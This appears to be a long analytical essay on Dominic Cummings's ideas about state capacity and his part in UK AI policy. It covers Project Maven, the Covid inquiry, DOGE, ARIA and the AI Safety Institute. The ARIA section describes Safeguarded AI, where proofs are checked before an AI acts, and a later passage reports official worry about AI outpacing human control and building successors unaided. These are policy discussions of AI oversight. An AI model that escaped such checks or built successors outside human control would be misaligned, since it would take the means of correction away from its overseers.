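Cummings told the Oxford audience in 2024 that the West had suffered a "talent collapse". According to City Journal, he said the Whitehall of 1795 was astonishingly similar to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, because William Pitt's ministers promoted young people, moved fast and took procurement seriously. He argued that people with those abilities now start companies.

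This is a flattering picture of a system that ran on patronage. When Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan reviewed the civil service in 1854, they complained that its jobs appealed chiefly to "the unambitious, and the indolent or incapable". They recommended competitive exams and promotion on merit, and their reforms produced the permanent, politically neutral service that Cummings wants to replace. He may be right that it now keeps out unusual people. But the earlier system, which let politicians pick whom they liked, also filled offices with the wrong people.

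His strongest evidence is how much depends on the prime minister. He told Patel that a defence secretary can dismiss only the three or so advisers he brought in himself. Nobody below the prime minister can order the removal of a failing senior official, so in a crisis everything ends up in Number 10. In March 2020, officials told Cummings that protective equipment for hospitals would not arrive until the summer because it always came from China by ship, though demand was going to peak within a month. The prime minister had to personally authorise setting aside the rules and sending planes.

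Many people who study British government agree that the centre is weak. In 2024 a commission set up by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, proposed merging Number 10 and parts of the Cabinet Office into a prime minister's department. Its members thought the existing system could be repaired. Some of Cummings's own remarks support them. He told Patel that a British prime minister has in many ways more power than an American president and faces fewer legal limits. He has also said Johnson was startled to learn that he could reject the appointments officials sent him to approve. If he is right, the government machine is less of an obstacle than prime ministers who don't use their powers. Cummings makes this criticism of Johnson, who wanted to make peace with the media after the 2019 election when Cummings wanted to rebuild Number 10.

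### Project Maven

In 2019 Cummings gave Project Maven as an example of how to get round all this. American drones were filming far more than analysts could watch, and most of the footage disappeared unseen. In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, set up a team to use AI to count the vehicles and people in the videos. The six founding members were not experts in AI or even computer science, so they had to win over people who were. Most of those experts worked outside the defence industry and found Pentagon contracts too slow and painful to bother with.

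In a normal Pentagon purchase, one organisation defines what the forces need, another develops it and a third puts it into use, each waiting for the one before to finish. Maven's team did all three at once. People labelled more than 150,000 images by hand to train the software, while drone analysts tried early versions and reported their faults. Analysts working on the war against Islamic State had the first algorithms in early December 2017, just over six months after the money arrived.

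Cummings took this account from an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which called Maven's success "frankly incredible". The article came out the same month as the software, when the evidence of success was that the team had met its deadline and the users were pleased. Nobody could yet say how the software would affect the conduct of a war.

Later evidence is less favourable. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) describes an American raid in Syria in October 2019, during which Maven's software spotted a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the commander called in a strike. According to the survivor, the men inside were farm labourers on their way home, and two of them died. The US military rejected his claim. Shabibi also found that harm to civilians in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there in December 2017. This does not prove that the software was responsible, because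 the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted, but Shabibi found no evidence that it made strikes safer.

### Maven in the Iran war

Google left the project in 2018 after its staff protested, and the data company Palantir took a leading part. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, radar and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, then suggests which unit should strike a target and with what weapons.

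Its biggest test was the war that America and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. By July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

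On the first day a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab. By O'Connor's count, it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The building had once belonged to a naval base. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a *Los Angeles Times* report that an analyst had noticed the change in 2019 and written a note, but nobody involved in the strike saw it because the computer systems were not connected. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says sources told CNN that the targeting software carried warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that senior officers ignored them for "expediency".

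How far AI was to blame is still in dispute. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed human reviewers working with outdated information. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), an unreleased Pentagon review reportedly found several causes, including too much reliance on Maven and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

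This counts against using speed as the measure of success, but it doesn't refute what Cummings wrote about small teams, since six people did get useful software to analysts in six months. Minab was a basic failure by the standards of the missile and moon programmes he admires, because people in one part of the organisation learned something important that never reached the people who needed it. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. People can easily mistake those checks, and the staff who make them, for bureaucracy.

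### Covid and the inquiry

Cummings's main evidence against the British state is its handling of Covid. On 26 May 2021 he gave evidence to two committees of MPs for about seven hours. He said that tens of thousands of people had died unnecessarily, and that until mid-March 2020 the official plan was to let the virus spread in a single wave until enough people were immune. He accused the health secretary, Matt Hancock, of repeated lying, which Hancock denied. He said Johnson had rejected advice to lock down again in September 2020. He also apologised for his own failures, including not sounding the alarm sooner.

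The public inquiry led by Heather Hallett has supported much of this. Its first report, in July 2024, found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza, and that groupthink had gone unchallenged. The second, in November 2025, judged the response "too little, too late" and called February 2020 a lost month. It cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave, and criticised Johnson's delays in autumn 2020.

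His other claims have less support. The MPs concluded that the government never adopted herd immunity as its goal, though in practice it had accepted that mass infection was inevitable. One of the committee chairmen said the charges against Hancock remained unproven because Cummings had not sent the documents he had promised. However, two senior officials later told the inquiry that they too had found Hancock unreliable.

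Hallett called Cummings himself a destabilising influence whose behaviour helped create a culture of fear and distrust in Number 10. She criticised his offensive and misogynistic language, and found that he had gone well beyond an adviser's proper role. The culture of fear matters for his theory because an organisation can't find out about bad news early if people are afraid to speak. Cummings rejects the inquiry and calls it the "Fake Inquiry".

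Cummings's record of predictions also needs a correction. On 25 May 2020, defending his journey to Durham during the lockdown, he told reporters that he had written the year before about the possible threat of coronaviruses. Archived copies of his blog showed that in April 2020 someone had edited a post of 4 March 2019 about accidents in virus laboratories, adding a passage from an article that mentioned the SARS coronavirus. He had warned in 2019 that laboratory accidents could start a pandemic. But he wants governments to score their own predictions honestly, and he should not have let a later addition pass as part of his original warning.

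### From virus research to AI

His most direct argument about AI is based on the same laboratories. "Gain-of-function" research alters a virus, sometimes making it spread more easily, to learn how it might evolve. Cummings told the Oxford audience that regulating this research was "almost trivially simple" compared with AI, since experts could weigh the risks and benefits and set rules. Even the people building AI disagree about what it will do. Governments had failed to regulate the research before Covid and had not changed course afterwards. He argued that if they can't manage gain-of-function research, they will not manage AI.

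By Cummings's own account, governments failed at virus research because of bad incentives and inattention, not because it was too difficult. Those causes vary from field to field, so failure there does not imply failure with AI. Few voters had heard of gain-of-function research before 2020, and in America the agency that funded much of it also helped to oversee it. AI gets far more public attention, which may bring better rules or just hastier ones. Governments can also change course. America paused funding for some of these experiments from 2014 to 2017, and in May 2025, six months after Cummings spoke, Donald Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for the most dangerous kind.

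Britain has a good record of regulating another contentious technology, embryo research. After the first birth by in vitro fertilisation in 1978, the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry, and in 1990 Parliament created a regulator that still exists. Warnock's committee had to settle questions on which experts and the public disagreed deeply, but it had time to do so because embryo research was not advancing as fast as AI is. The Vaccine Taskforce and the AI Security Institute may also be exceptions to the incapacity Cummings describes.

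Failure in one field is some evidence about another when both involve the same people and incentives. The British state's failures in other fields are therefore a reason to expect trouble with AI, but they don't justify Cummings's conclusion that success is "practically impossible to imagine".

### Musk's attempt in Washington

If the system cannot reform itself, outsiders might reform it. In Oxford, Cummings named Musk as one of the people who would once have run something like the Manhattan Project for the government. Trump had announced a week earlier that Musk would help lead a Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to cut waste.

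DOGE had much of what Cummings recommends, including small teams of young engineers and a president willing to override the normal rules. Musk had talked of cutting $2 trillion a year. By October 2025 DOGE claimed on its website to have saved $214 billion in total, but reporters could not verify the figure, and it included serious errors. Federal spending rose that year, since most of it goes on pensions, health care, defence and interest, and cancelling contracts does little to reduce these. The civilian workforce shrank by about 9% in 2025, and the administration closed USAID, the foreign aid agency. It also dismissed staff who looked after nuclear weapons, then tried to get most of them back within days. Musk left in May, and by November a senior official had said that DOGE no longer existed as a central body.

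Cummings could say that this was a poor trial of his ideas. General Groves had one clear job and sole charge of it, whereas the White House told a court that Musk was not even DOGE's administrator. In *People, Ideas, Machines XVI* (2026), Cummings called it tragic that the Trump White House had not focused on "internal regime change". But DOGE showed that outsiders with a president's backing can remove people and programmes much faster than they can build replacements.

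### From a new institution to regime change

In 2019 Cummings still hoped that an unusual kind of politics could reduce the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. He thought this required several large changes at about the same time. Powerful people would have to learn better ways of getting things done, and the world would need a new institution it trusted. To force this through, a "weird alliance" of technical people and political renegades would mobilise the public and surround the insiders. He admitted that this sounded impractical. The following January he advertised for "weirdos" to join him in Number 10, and the *Observer* columnist John Naughton, in *Cummings* (2020), judged that he had plenty of ideas but little strategy.

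By 2026 Cummings had largely given up on existing governments. In *AI and power* (Cummings, 2026), published on 30 October after a trip to San Francisco, he mocks officials and journalists who had dismissed AI as a scam and then ignored its solutions to famous mathematical problems. He calls his own views "highly incoherent". He expects AI to be more destructive than optimists think, and he thinks regulation by "the old regimes" would mostly make things worse. He hopes AI will speed up the replacement of these regimes, because he believes they are leading their countries towards violence and war.

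The change makes sense if incompetent governments are the greater danger, and bad regulation can do harm, as Cummings says. But in 2019 he feared an arms race in which companies and states would rush to build something they could not control. A race without rules can also do harm, and companies have no more reason to slow down now than they had then. If governments should not restrain them, someone else must.

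Critics also say that Cummings has no theory of democratic consent. In *The rage of Dominic Cummings*, Merrick (2025) argues that he is pessimistic about what democracies can achieve, and traces this to his admiration for Lee Kuan Yew, who built modern Singapore. Lee combined free markets with severe limits on political freedom, and his party has governed since 1959. Cummings would answer that, unlike most of his critics, he has won a referendum and helped to win a general election. He argues that a party could win a large majority on some of Lee's ideas, and that national revival is "not mainly a technocratic project". But he says much less about who would check his new regime, or what it should do when voters turn against it, than about how it would gain power.

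The timing of Cummings's plans is also a problem. He wants to close the Cabinet Office, and he has predicted that four years of a serious government, together with AI, would retire or replace more than 95% of the people he calls "NPCs", after video game characters that no player controls. Britain need not hold a general election until August 2029. In November 2026 Shane Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at a provisional 65%. If it arrives by then, the new government would be dismantling the centre of the state just when it needed a working one. Groves did not face this problem because, although he built his organisation outside the normal routines, he could draw on the Army Corps of Engineers and a Treasury that lent him thousands of tons of silver for his magnets.

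## What he built in government and his part in UK AI safety policy

Cummings spent 16 months in Number 10, mostly on Brexit and Covid, but he also started a data team, a research agency and a plan for AI in defence. He helped set up the Vaccine Taskforce, the small unit that bought and backed Covid vaccines for Britain in 2020. His part in Britain's AI safety policy is harder to establish, because most of that policy came after he left.

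### Weirdos and Seeing Rooms

Three weeks after the December 2019 election, Cummings advertised on his blog for people to work in Number 10. He wanted data scientists, software developers, economists, project managers and "weirdos and misfits with odd skills", and told them to apply to a Gmail address. He hoped to find people good enough to make him largely redundant within a year.

Andrew Sabisky, the best-known recruit, had done well in forecasting tournaments. He resigned in February 2020, soon after joining, when journalists found his old online comments about race and intelligence and about compulsory contraception. Cummings had avoided the usual recruitment process because he thought it screened out unusual people. But that process also includes background checks, and a basic search would have found the comments.

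In a blog post of June 2019, a month before he entered Number 10, Cummings had described the "Seeing Rooms" he wanted such people to build. He took the idea from Bret Victor, a designer of computer interfaces, who had imagined a workshop where engineers could see what was happening inside a machine, how it had changed over time and how it would behave with different settings. In a Seeing Room, ministers discussing an epidemic could change an assumption about the virus and watch the forecast of hospital admissions change, instead of reading a paper with a single forecast. Cummings complained that the Cabinet room had hardly changed since July 1914.

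Cummings told Patel that staff in Number 10 could not even write a press release together in a shared document. Two parts of the security services argued for months about whether Google Docs or Microsoft Teams was easier for China and Russia to intercept, until Number 10 got GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, to build a system. In his Covid testimony, he said the data system in mid-March 2020 consisted of the head of the NHS in England reading out intensive care figures from pieces of paper, while Cummings wrote them on a whiteboard and used his phone to double them.

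In autumn 2020 Cummings moved much of his staff next door to the Cabinet Office, into an open-plan space with large screens that newspapers compared to NASA's mission control. The government opened a National Situation Centre for crises the following year. These rooms are useful for showing ministers what is happening, but Victor's idea depended on models that people could question and adjust, which are much harder to build for a country than for a machine.

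### 10DS

In *Snippets 10*, a March 2023 post, Cummings says he began building a data science team for the prime minister in January 2020, partly to help Number 10 deal with AI. The team became known as 10DS, and Laura Gilbert, who had a doctorate in particle physics, ran it from September 2020. Cummings told the Oxford audience in 2024 that its technical experts sat 30 metres from the prime minister.

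The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2020) spoke to 17 contractors, former officials and members of Cummings's team about his plans. It reported that he imagined computer networks across departments feeding data into algorithms, in a system that would displace many officials. 10DS was more modest. It analysed data for the prime minister, trained senior officials in using evidence and ran hackathons. In 2023 Gilbert went on to set up the Incubator for AI, which builds software for departments.

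Cummings has given two accounts of what happened to 10DS. In *Snippets 10* he wrote that Johnson marginalised the team and that Liz Truss moved it out of the prime minister's office on her first day, in September 2022. In the conversation that City Journal published, he said Keir Starmer signed a document on his first day, in July 2024, approving the team's "destruction".

Both could be true only if the team had recovered in between, which it seems to have done. In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government's new unit for studying the risks of the most advanced AI, reported that 10DS was helping it with computing. The Institute for Government reported that 10DS moved to the Cabinet Office under Starmer, and thought this left Number 10 short of analytical expertise. But the *Observer* journalist Rachel Sylvester later reported that 20 "innovation fellows" were about to join 10DS.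 (Officials could also compete for a place, but only 10 of the 1,500 who entered passed the maths test.) So Cummings was right that the Cabinet Office had taken the team from the prime minister, but the team survived. The detail about Starmer's first day comes only from Cummings.

### Faculty

Some of the new data experts came from Faculty, a London AI firm Cummings knew from 2016, when it was called ASI Data Science and worked for Vote Leave. Its chief executive was Marc Warner, whose brother Ben had also worked there. Ben joined Cummings in Number 10 and attended meetings of the government's scientific advisers on Covid.

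In May 2020 the *Guardian* reported that Faculty had won at least seven government contracts in 18 months. Faculty and Palantir also helped the NHS build a store of Covid data during the pandemic. Theodore Agnew, a minister in the Cabinet Office, owned £90,000 of shares in Faculty. Critics said these links created a conflict of interest and called for an inquiry. Faculty said it had won its contracts through the proper processes and denied receiving special treatment.

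Reporters did not show that Cummings had intervened to get Faculty a contract, and the firm had skills that the government badly needed in March 2020. But under his methods, in which a leader hires people he has worked with before and sets aside procurement rules, outsiders can't tell whether a firm won a contract because it was the best or because he knew it. In *Snippets 10* Cummings recommended Marc Warner as one of 12 people to follow on AI.

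### ARIA

In March 2021 Cummings told MPs on the science committee that he had set Johnson four conditions for coming to Number 10. Johnson had to be serious about Brexit, double the science budget, create an agency like ARPA and let him change how Whitehall worked. Cummings wanted the agency to have a director, a few trustees and "extreme freedom" from ministers and officials.

He got most of this. The government promised £800 million in the March 2020 budget, and Kwasi Kwarteng, the business secretary, took the plan forward after Cummings left. In 2022 Parliament passed a law creating the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA does not have to follow the normal procurement rules or answer freedom of information requests, and ministers cannot close it for its first ten years. Ilan Gur, an American who had worked at the US energy department's version of ARPA, became the first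 chief executive, with the investor Matt Clifford as chair. As at ARPA, programme directors choose a problem and fund teams to work on it.

A month before Cummings appeared, the MPs had complained that ARIA was "a brand in search of a product". The original ARPA had the Pentagon as a customer, whereas nobody has to use what ARIA funds. Cummings did not want ministers to choose ARIA's mission because he thought they would choose something safe. Both concerns are reasonable, and it is too soon to settle the matter by ARIA's results, since ARPA's computing work took a decade or more to prove useful.

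ARIA's main work on AI safety is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme designed by its director, David Dalrymple. He wants people to be able to use a powerful AI without having to trust it. Suppose an AI is to run an electricity grid. Engineers first write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what must not happen, such as a hospital losing power. The AI then produces a plan for running the grid and a proof that, if the model is right, the chance of breaking the specification is below an agreed limit. A separate program checks the proof, and the plan goes ahead only if the proof is valid. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so this program can be simple enough for people to understand even if they can't understand the AI.

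This is one possible answer to Yudkowsky's worry about having to get it right on the first try, because the checking happens before the AI can act. The weak point is the model, because a proof about the grid doesn't protect against failures the model leaves out, and nobody knows how to model a whole society adequately. The method therefore suits power stations better than general-purpose assistants. Cummings can take some credit for the agency, but Dalrymple and ARIA's leaders chose this programme after he had left.

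Cummings argues that ARIA needed Brexit because EU law on procurement and state aid would have got in the way. Leaving did make it simpler to exempt the agency, but Brexit helped ARIA mainly by putting Cummings in a position to demand it. EU procurement law covers research services only when the public body pays the full cost and keeps the benefits for itself, and state aid law lets governments fund basic research in universities. Germany founded a similar agency, SPRIND, in 2019. It struggled with red tape until the German parliament loosened the rules in 2023, which suggests that much of the problem came from German rules rather than EU ones.

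### The defence settlement

On 19 November 2020, six days after Cummings left Number 10, Johnson announced an extra £16.5 billion for defence over four years. The plan included a new agency for AI, a cyber force and a space command. Cummings had pushed to spend money on new technology instead of old equipment, though Johnson and the defence secretary, Ben Wallace, also wanted a large settlement and had to persuade the Treasury to agree to it.

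The AI agency opened in 2022 as the Defence AI Centre, a unit inside the Ministry of Defence. In January 2025 MPs on the defence committee found a gap between what the ministry said about AI and what it did, and thought it still treated AI as a specialist subject. This arrangement is quite different from the independent team with one job that Cummings admired in Project Maven.

He had even less success at stopping old projects. In *Snippets 10* he says he got agreement in 2020 to scrap Ajax, an armoured vehicle that was years late, and that others reversed the decision as soon as he left. In late 2025 the army suspended use of the vehicle after about 30 soldiers fell ill on an exercise. Governments find it easier to add a budget for AI than to cancel a project that already has a factory and a workforce, and if an adviser leaves before a cancellation is final, it probably won't happen.

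### The Vaccine Taskforce as a model

The Vaccine Taskforce has influenced AI policy more than anything else Cummings was involved in. He told Patel that he and others saw in March 2020 that the normal system could not buy vaccines fast enough. They persuaded Johnson to create a separate body and tell it to ignore British and EU procurement rules. The chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, had pressed for the new body, and the investor Kate Bingham ran it. It bought several types of vaccine before anyone knew which would work, much as Groves had pursued several ways of making the bomb's fuel.

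British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* attributes the Vaccine Taskforce's success to measurable aims, sweeping powers across departments, a protected budget and a willingness to take risks. AI safety has no measure as clear as the number of vaccine doses. A government can count the models it has tested, but it cannot easily tell whether the tests have made anyone safer.

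In *Snippets 10*, Cummings wrote that the "only partial way through" on AI was for Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, to appoint someone who reported directly to him, as Johnson had done for vaccines. In April 2023 the government gave £100 million to a taskforce on the models behind systems like ChatGPT, and in June Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth to chair it. The government promised Hogarth the same "agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

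Ministers had announced a taskforce earlier in March, before Cummings published the post, so this may not have been a response to his advice, though it looks like one. The vaccine comparison was also an obvious one, since the vaccine programme was the British government's best-known recent success. The copy was only partial, because Hogarth reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary, and his unit followed the normal Treasury controls.

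### Where the AI safety policy came from

Cummings wore an OpenAI T-shirt when he arrived at Number 10 in July 2019, hoping to make people think about politics and technology. Two months later, Johnson asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) notes that no policy immediately followed. The government continued to leave AI to existing regulators, who dealt mainly with problems such as bias. The paper adds that in 2018 a House of Lords committee had proposed a global AI summit in London, though the committee was concerned with ethics and thought fears of superintelligence disproportionate.

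The best evidence that concern about AI passed through Cummings's team comes from James Phillips, who advised the prime minister on science and technology. In *Mind games*, Phillips (2023) calls himself one of Cummings's "weirdos and misfits" and writes that his team often spoke to AI researchers while he was in Number 10. The researchers told them that companies believed they were much closer to superintelligence than they said in public, and some of the researchers were frightened of what they were building.

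Phillips kept working on the issue after he left. He and three others wrote *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023), a report that Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague published in June 2023. It called for a national laboratory to test advanced AI. A month later he discussed the risk of extinction with Yudkowsky in *Should we fear AI?* (Phillips and Yudkowsky, 2023). So at least one person from Cummings's team helped make the case publicly while Sunak was deciding what to do. Phillips does not say that Cummings directed any of this, or that the team's alarm changed policy in 2020.

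The other links are through people and shared ideas. Cummings had recommended Hogarth's essay in 2019, and Hogarth was another of the 12 people on his 2023 list. Clifford, the chair of ARIA, was vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board and one of Sunak's two representatives for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, came from Number 10, and Hogarth praised his "General Groves energy" in the Taskforce's first report. Hogarth and Cummings admired the same things, but Sunak made the appointments, two and a half years after Cummings left government.

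There are simpler explanations for the timing. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and Ritchie and colleagues say it convinced many people that Britain's light-touch approach might not be enough. In May 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and all three signed a statement that month comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

Clifford gave MPs his own account a week after the summit, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He said Sunak had seen in the summer that existing models were already surprising their makers, and that companies would spend 10 to 100 times as much on the next ones. Nobody could predict what the next models would be able to do, so Sunak wanted to act before they came out.

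This explains the policy better than anything Cummings did. Without ChatGPT, a warning from his former team would probably have had as little effect in 2023 as in 2020. But when Sunak wanted to move quickly, he could draw on people who had been thinking about the problem for years, and Cummings had helped bring a few of them into government.

### Bletchley and its critics

Clifford said his team would have been happy just to get AI safety onto the international agenda, but the summit achieved more. Twenty-eight countries, including America and China, signed a declaration on the risks and agreed to produce a scientific report under Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release, though Clifford admitted that they could abandon the agreement the next day. The UK government's *Prime Minister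 launches new AI Safety Institute* announced that the Taskforce would become permanent as the AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025.

More than 100 organisations, including trade unions and human rights groups, signed an open letter complaining that the summit had shut out the people AI would affect most. Gill noted the complaints about its "narrow cast list" in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, but thought Sunak deserved credit for trying to lead. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning professor at Cambridge, told the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) inquiry that there was a "very serious danger of regulatory capture", in which big companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. Hogarth had invested in Anthropic, though he had to follow the department's conflict-of-interest policy.

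Emran Mian, the senior official responsible, told MPs that people had "massively oversold" the division between present harms and existential risks. At the summit, the Taskforce had demonstrated a model giving less ambitious advice to someone who seemed working class. That answers the charge that the Taskforce ignored bias, but it doesn't answer Lawrence's worry, which Phillips shared. Phillips warned that companies were in effect writing their own tests, and he wanted an independent body to audit models before release. The network was narrow, but some people in it were asking for tougher rules than the companies wanted.

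Cummings criticised Sunak's AI agenda in *Snippets 10*, before Sunak announced the summit. "So far they've botched it", he wrote, and he thought Number 10 was unlikely to recover. He said Whitehall had almost no top technical talent, and complained that the government might buy 3,000 AI chips when a serious plan needed about 100,000.

Cummings was too pessimistic about talent. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, his department employed one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI. Eleven weeks later the team had more than 50 years of such experience in total. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's cyber security agency, concluded in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the summit had moved the world forward on AI safety. Cummings was more accurate about chips. Isambard-AI, the national AI supercomputer that opened in Bristol in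 2025, has about 5,400 chips.

### Starmer and Burnham

In August 2024 Starmer's government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, because the Conservatives had not set aside the money. But in January 2025 it accepted Clifford's plan to increase public computing power for AI twentyfold by 2030, and in June it revived the Edinburgh project with up to £750 million. Labour had promised to regulate the most powerful models, but a year after the election it had not introduced a law.

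In July 2026 the UK government, by then led by Andy Burnham instead of Starmer, again used the Vaccine Taskforce as a model. Its *AI to power change at the heart of government* announced a new AI Taskforce and cited the vaccine one as proof of what an empowered unit could do. Vallance, now a lord, would chair the new taskforce. The announcement also credited him with leading the Vaccine Taskforce, though Bingham had led it. AISI moved from the technology department to a new office combining Number 10 with the core of the Cabinet Office.

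Cummings had wanted AI expertise close to the prime minister, but the new Taskforce has no single person clearly in charge. Vallance chairs it and reports to Burnham. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, "will lead" it, and it reports to him and the head of the civil service. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) then reported that Ilott, too, would lead it. The Taskforce's aims include economic growth, better public services and the government's whole AI strategy, whereas Bingham's task was to get vaccines.

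AISI now also warns the prime minister about AI. On 30 November 2026, at Burnham's request, it published a letter briefing him on the growing risks. According to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he told MPs that the institute believed, but was not certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He was particularly worried about AI systems that build better ones with little or no human involvement. The institute's annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart.

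*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out what Burnham wants from other countries. People should be able to tell when an AI is going wrong and step in, developers should report incidents quickly and have independent experts check how they manage risks, and dangerous capabilities should stay out of the wrong hands. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and hopes to turn these principles into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. AISI is to publish proposed international standards and offer its expertise to other countries.

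Burnham's position now sounds closer to Cummings's 2019 views than Cummings's own position does. A month earlier, Cummings had written that regulation by existing governments would probably do more harm than good. Burnham's plan also needs Donald Trump's agreement, and Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.
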